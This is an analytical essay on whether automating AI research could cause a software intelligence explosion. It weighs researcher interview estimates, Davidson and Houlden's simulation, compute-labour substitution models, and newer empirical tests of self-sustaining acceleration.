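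If METR is right, AI has already multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.8, with people still doing or directing much of the work. Respondent 1's figure of 1.5 for the first three years' worth of progress would then look too low, since full automation should help at least as much as partial automation. Respondent 1 could still be right if the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is more accurate. Nothing observed so far tests the answers of 10 or 20.

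*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The five respondents could still be right that compute would become the main limit, because they were imagining a sudden 900-fold increase in labour. At Anthropic the increase has been gradual, and the company has been adding chips at the same time.

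## What do the answers imply for models of a software intelligence explosion?

The respondents estimated how big a jump in speed full automation would bring. A software intelligence explosion also requires the pace to keep rising after the jump, even though improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this second condition using r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software counts as having doubled when it improves in any way that is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

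Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month, in a field where the first two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting faster. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant. This corresponds to an r of 1, and progress accelerates when r is higher.

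Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would become about 30 times better within a year.

### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson estimate r from the past work of human researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency, so they leave out much of the benefit of new capabilities and of improvements made after training. Eth and Davidson think each could as much as double r, and their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

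This progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, which let researchers run more experiments each year and find the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Neither would continue if hardware stopped growing, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden later made similar adjustments one at a time. They started with r at 1.4 and raised it to 4 to account for capabilities and post-training. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because hardware would stay at one scale, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time.

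The cut from 4 to 3 looks small. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if compute used to grow at least as fast as the research workforce, holding it fixed should at least halve r. Cutting 4 to 2 and then applying the remaining cuts in proportion gives an r of about 0.8, which means progress would slow down. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies could not run more of those even when compute was growing. Still, this one debatable adjustment determines whether their central estimate of r is above or below 1. They allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

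### From the interviews to an initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company puts ASARA to work. Because their ASARA matches the interviews' scenario, they can use the answers directly as evidence about the initial speed-up. The overall answers average 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to get a tenfold speed-up in software, because they assume that software normally supplies half of AI progress. The gains that respondents estimated separately multiply to an average of 14, which doubles to 28. The 28 deserves less weight because the separate gains overlap.

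Their other methods included a simple economic model in which labour and compute matter equally and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In this model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for an overall speed-up of about 15 times.

Another estimate came from a survey for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. AI researchers said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Because a huge AI workforce would leave each worker with much less compute, *AI 2027* could combine this answer with further assumptions to estimate a 21-fold speed-up. But with ASARA, the compute available for each hour of thinking would fall 900-fold if total compute stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold cut in the survey is only about a third as large.

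In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) also added up the gains from particular sources for the same scenario. They estimated a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human coders but is worse at choosing experiments. For AI that matches the best human researchers in every respect, this method gave a 417-fold speed-up, but they settled on 25-fold after considering other methods, mainly surveys. They have since replaced this forecast with the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which AI speeds up research less before full automation.

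Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. They deliberately went lower than most of these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years' worth of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Growth in compute would add to this progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

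A simpler calculation shows how much the results depend on the initial speed-up. If the pace of software progress jumped once and then stayed constant, with compute fixed, software would have to improve six times as fast as normal to deliver three years' worth of overall progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten years' worth. About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's distribution for the initial speed-up lies above 6, and about 17% lies above 20. The full simulation gives almost the same results, 57% and 18%, presumably because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a year.

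The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. A constant pace would give a 21% chance of three years' worth of progress in four months, but the simulation gives 41%. The one-year results, however, depend mostly on the chosen range of 2 to 32, and the interviews were one of the main sources for that range.

### Do the interviews fit the model?

The step from 5 to 10 does not quite match the interviews. In the scenario, compute kept growing at its usual rate, so it would still contribute half of the normal rate of progress. If overall progress is 5 times normal and compute supplies 0.5 of that, software has to supply 4.5, which is nine times its usual 0.5, not ten. The difference matters more for cautious answers. A respondent who expected overall progress to be 1.5 times normal implied that software would improve twice as fast, but doubling the answer gives three times.

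A bigger problem is that the simulation holds compute fixed. Most respondents thought experiment compute would be the main limit even while it kept growing, so they would probably have given lower figures if the interviewer had told them it would stop growing. This matters most for their answers about ten or more years' worth of progress, because compute would have had longer to grow. The answers about the first few years better match an initial speed-up.

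The interviews are not good evidence about r. Its value depends on what happens as the AI systems doing the research improve, and nobody asked the respondents whether they were assuming that those systems would improve.

Davidson co-wrote the interview study and both of these papers. The model's agreement with the interviews is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

### Can labour replace compute?

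Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that extra labour can always make research faster, although each increase helps less than the last. Critics think that fixed compute would set a maximum speed. Economists describe the difference with this formula:

Y = [0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, all relative to their present levels. Holding compute fixed means setting K to 1. The number ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is below 0, Y has a ceiling, however large L becomes. If ρ is 0, Y equals √(KL), which has no ceiling.

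The table shows what the formula gives for different values of ρ. The two middle columns are worked examples rather than published estimates.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 316 | None |

The interviews' average answer, a software speed-up of 9 or 10, fits a ρ of about −0.2. With that ρ, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not make software progress more than 32 times faster. But the individual answers vary too widely to establish this value of ρ. An overall speed-up of 2 implies a ρ of about −0.6, and an overall speed-up of 20 implies a ρ slightly above 0.

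The example also treats 30 copies working 30 times as fast as 900 full units of labour. If the copies duplicate some of each other's work, as they do in Davidson and Houlden's economic model, they supply only about 230 units. The same average answer then fits a ρ between −0.15 and −0.1, and the ceiling rises from 32 to between about 100 and 450. The ceiling is therefore very sensitive to this assumption. Respondents also estimated the effect of a 900-fold increase in labour, so their answers are weak evidence about much larger increases.

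Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that an explosion would stop before software had become even ten times more efficient. Of the kinds of software it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, which suggests that the compute mattered. It also notes that automating much of the programming in research has so far brought only small gains. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the tenfold limit is based on an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is weak and that AI research could be an exception.

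Davidson replied in April 2025 with Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. They mostly cover short periods, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0 over longer ones, as businesses find new ways to make better use of plentiful labour. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

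Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. This is a strong objection to treating K as fixed if those experiments remain useful as the best models improve.

Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible because abundant labour could improve experiments in so many ways. If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress six times faster. Davidson prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This view is partly based on conversations with AI researchers about the same sorts of gains that the interviews covered, so the interviews are not an independent check on it.

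Davidson writes that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference early on. But with 900 times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 at −0.2 and 30 at 0. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses 0, which Davidson had earlier said was probably a bit too high. Their cautious choice of initial speed-up partly makes up for this at the start, but the simulation still has no compute ceiling later, when the AI workforce is much larger. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a large software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, where "large" means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

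Critics can reply that even if better algorithms let experiments use less compute, only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. Better algorithms also improve the best models, so an experiment must reach a higher level of capability to be informative, and the number of useful experiments stays the same. Davidson responds that companies could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because their largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the number of researchers also grew over that decade and may have made up for the loss. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* still rejects a software-only explosion, citing shortages of experiment compute and real-world data.

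### An attempt to measure it

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine how easily compute can replace labour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

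They measured the response as an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to a ρ of 0, and anything lower means that fixed compute sets a ceiling. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute substitute easily for each other, with no ceiling. In a second version, they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

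The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies bought so much more compute that wages fell as a share of their spending, as would happen if compute could easily replace researchers' labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace researchers, depending on which experiments matter.

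The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, just low enough to imply a ceiling.

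### Measuring the feedback directly

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, proposed a way to test for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that speeds up even when human staff and compute stop growing. The test uses an estimate of how much more productive research becomes when AI gets a little better, and it doesn't require knowing exactly how labour and compute combine.

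They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly triple every year, and that each 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must then make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

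The evidence suggests a smaller gain so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions a private estimate of 1.7 times by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which would be only about 3% per point. To reach the threshold, the 16-point increase would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

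This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, because Anthropic was adding chips as well as better AI, while the 15% threshold applies to a company whose staff and compute have stopped growing. The gain per point is also probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

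The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, not three. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would be about 7%, and the 9% gain would already exceed it. The threshold could also be higher. The calculation assumes that better algorithms improve AI as much as an equivalent increase in compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. If that remains true, better algorithms would achieve less on a fixed stock of chips, and each point would have to raise research productivity by more than 15%.
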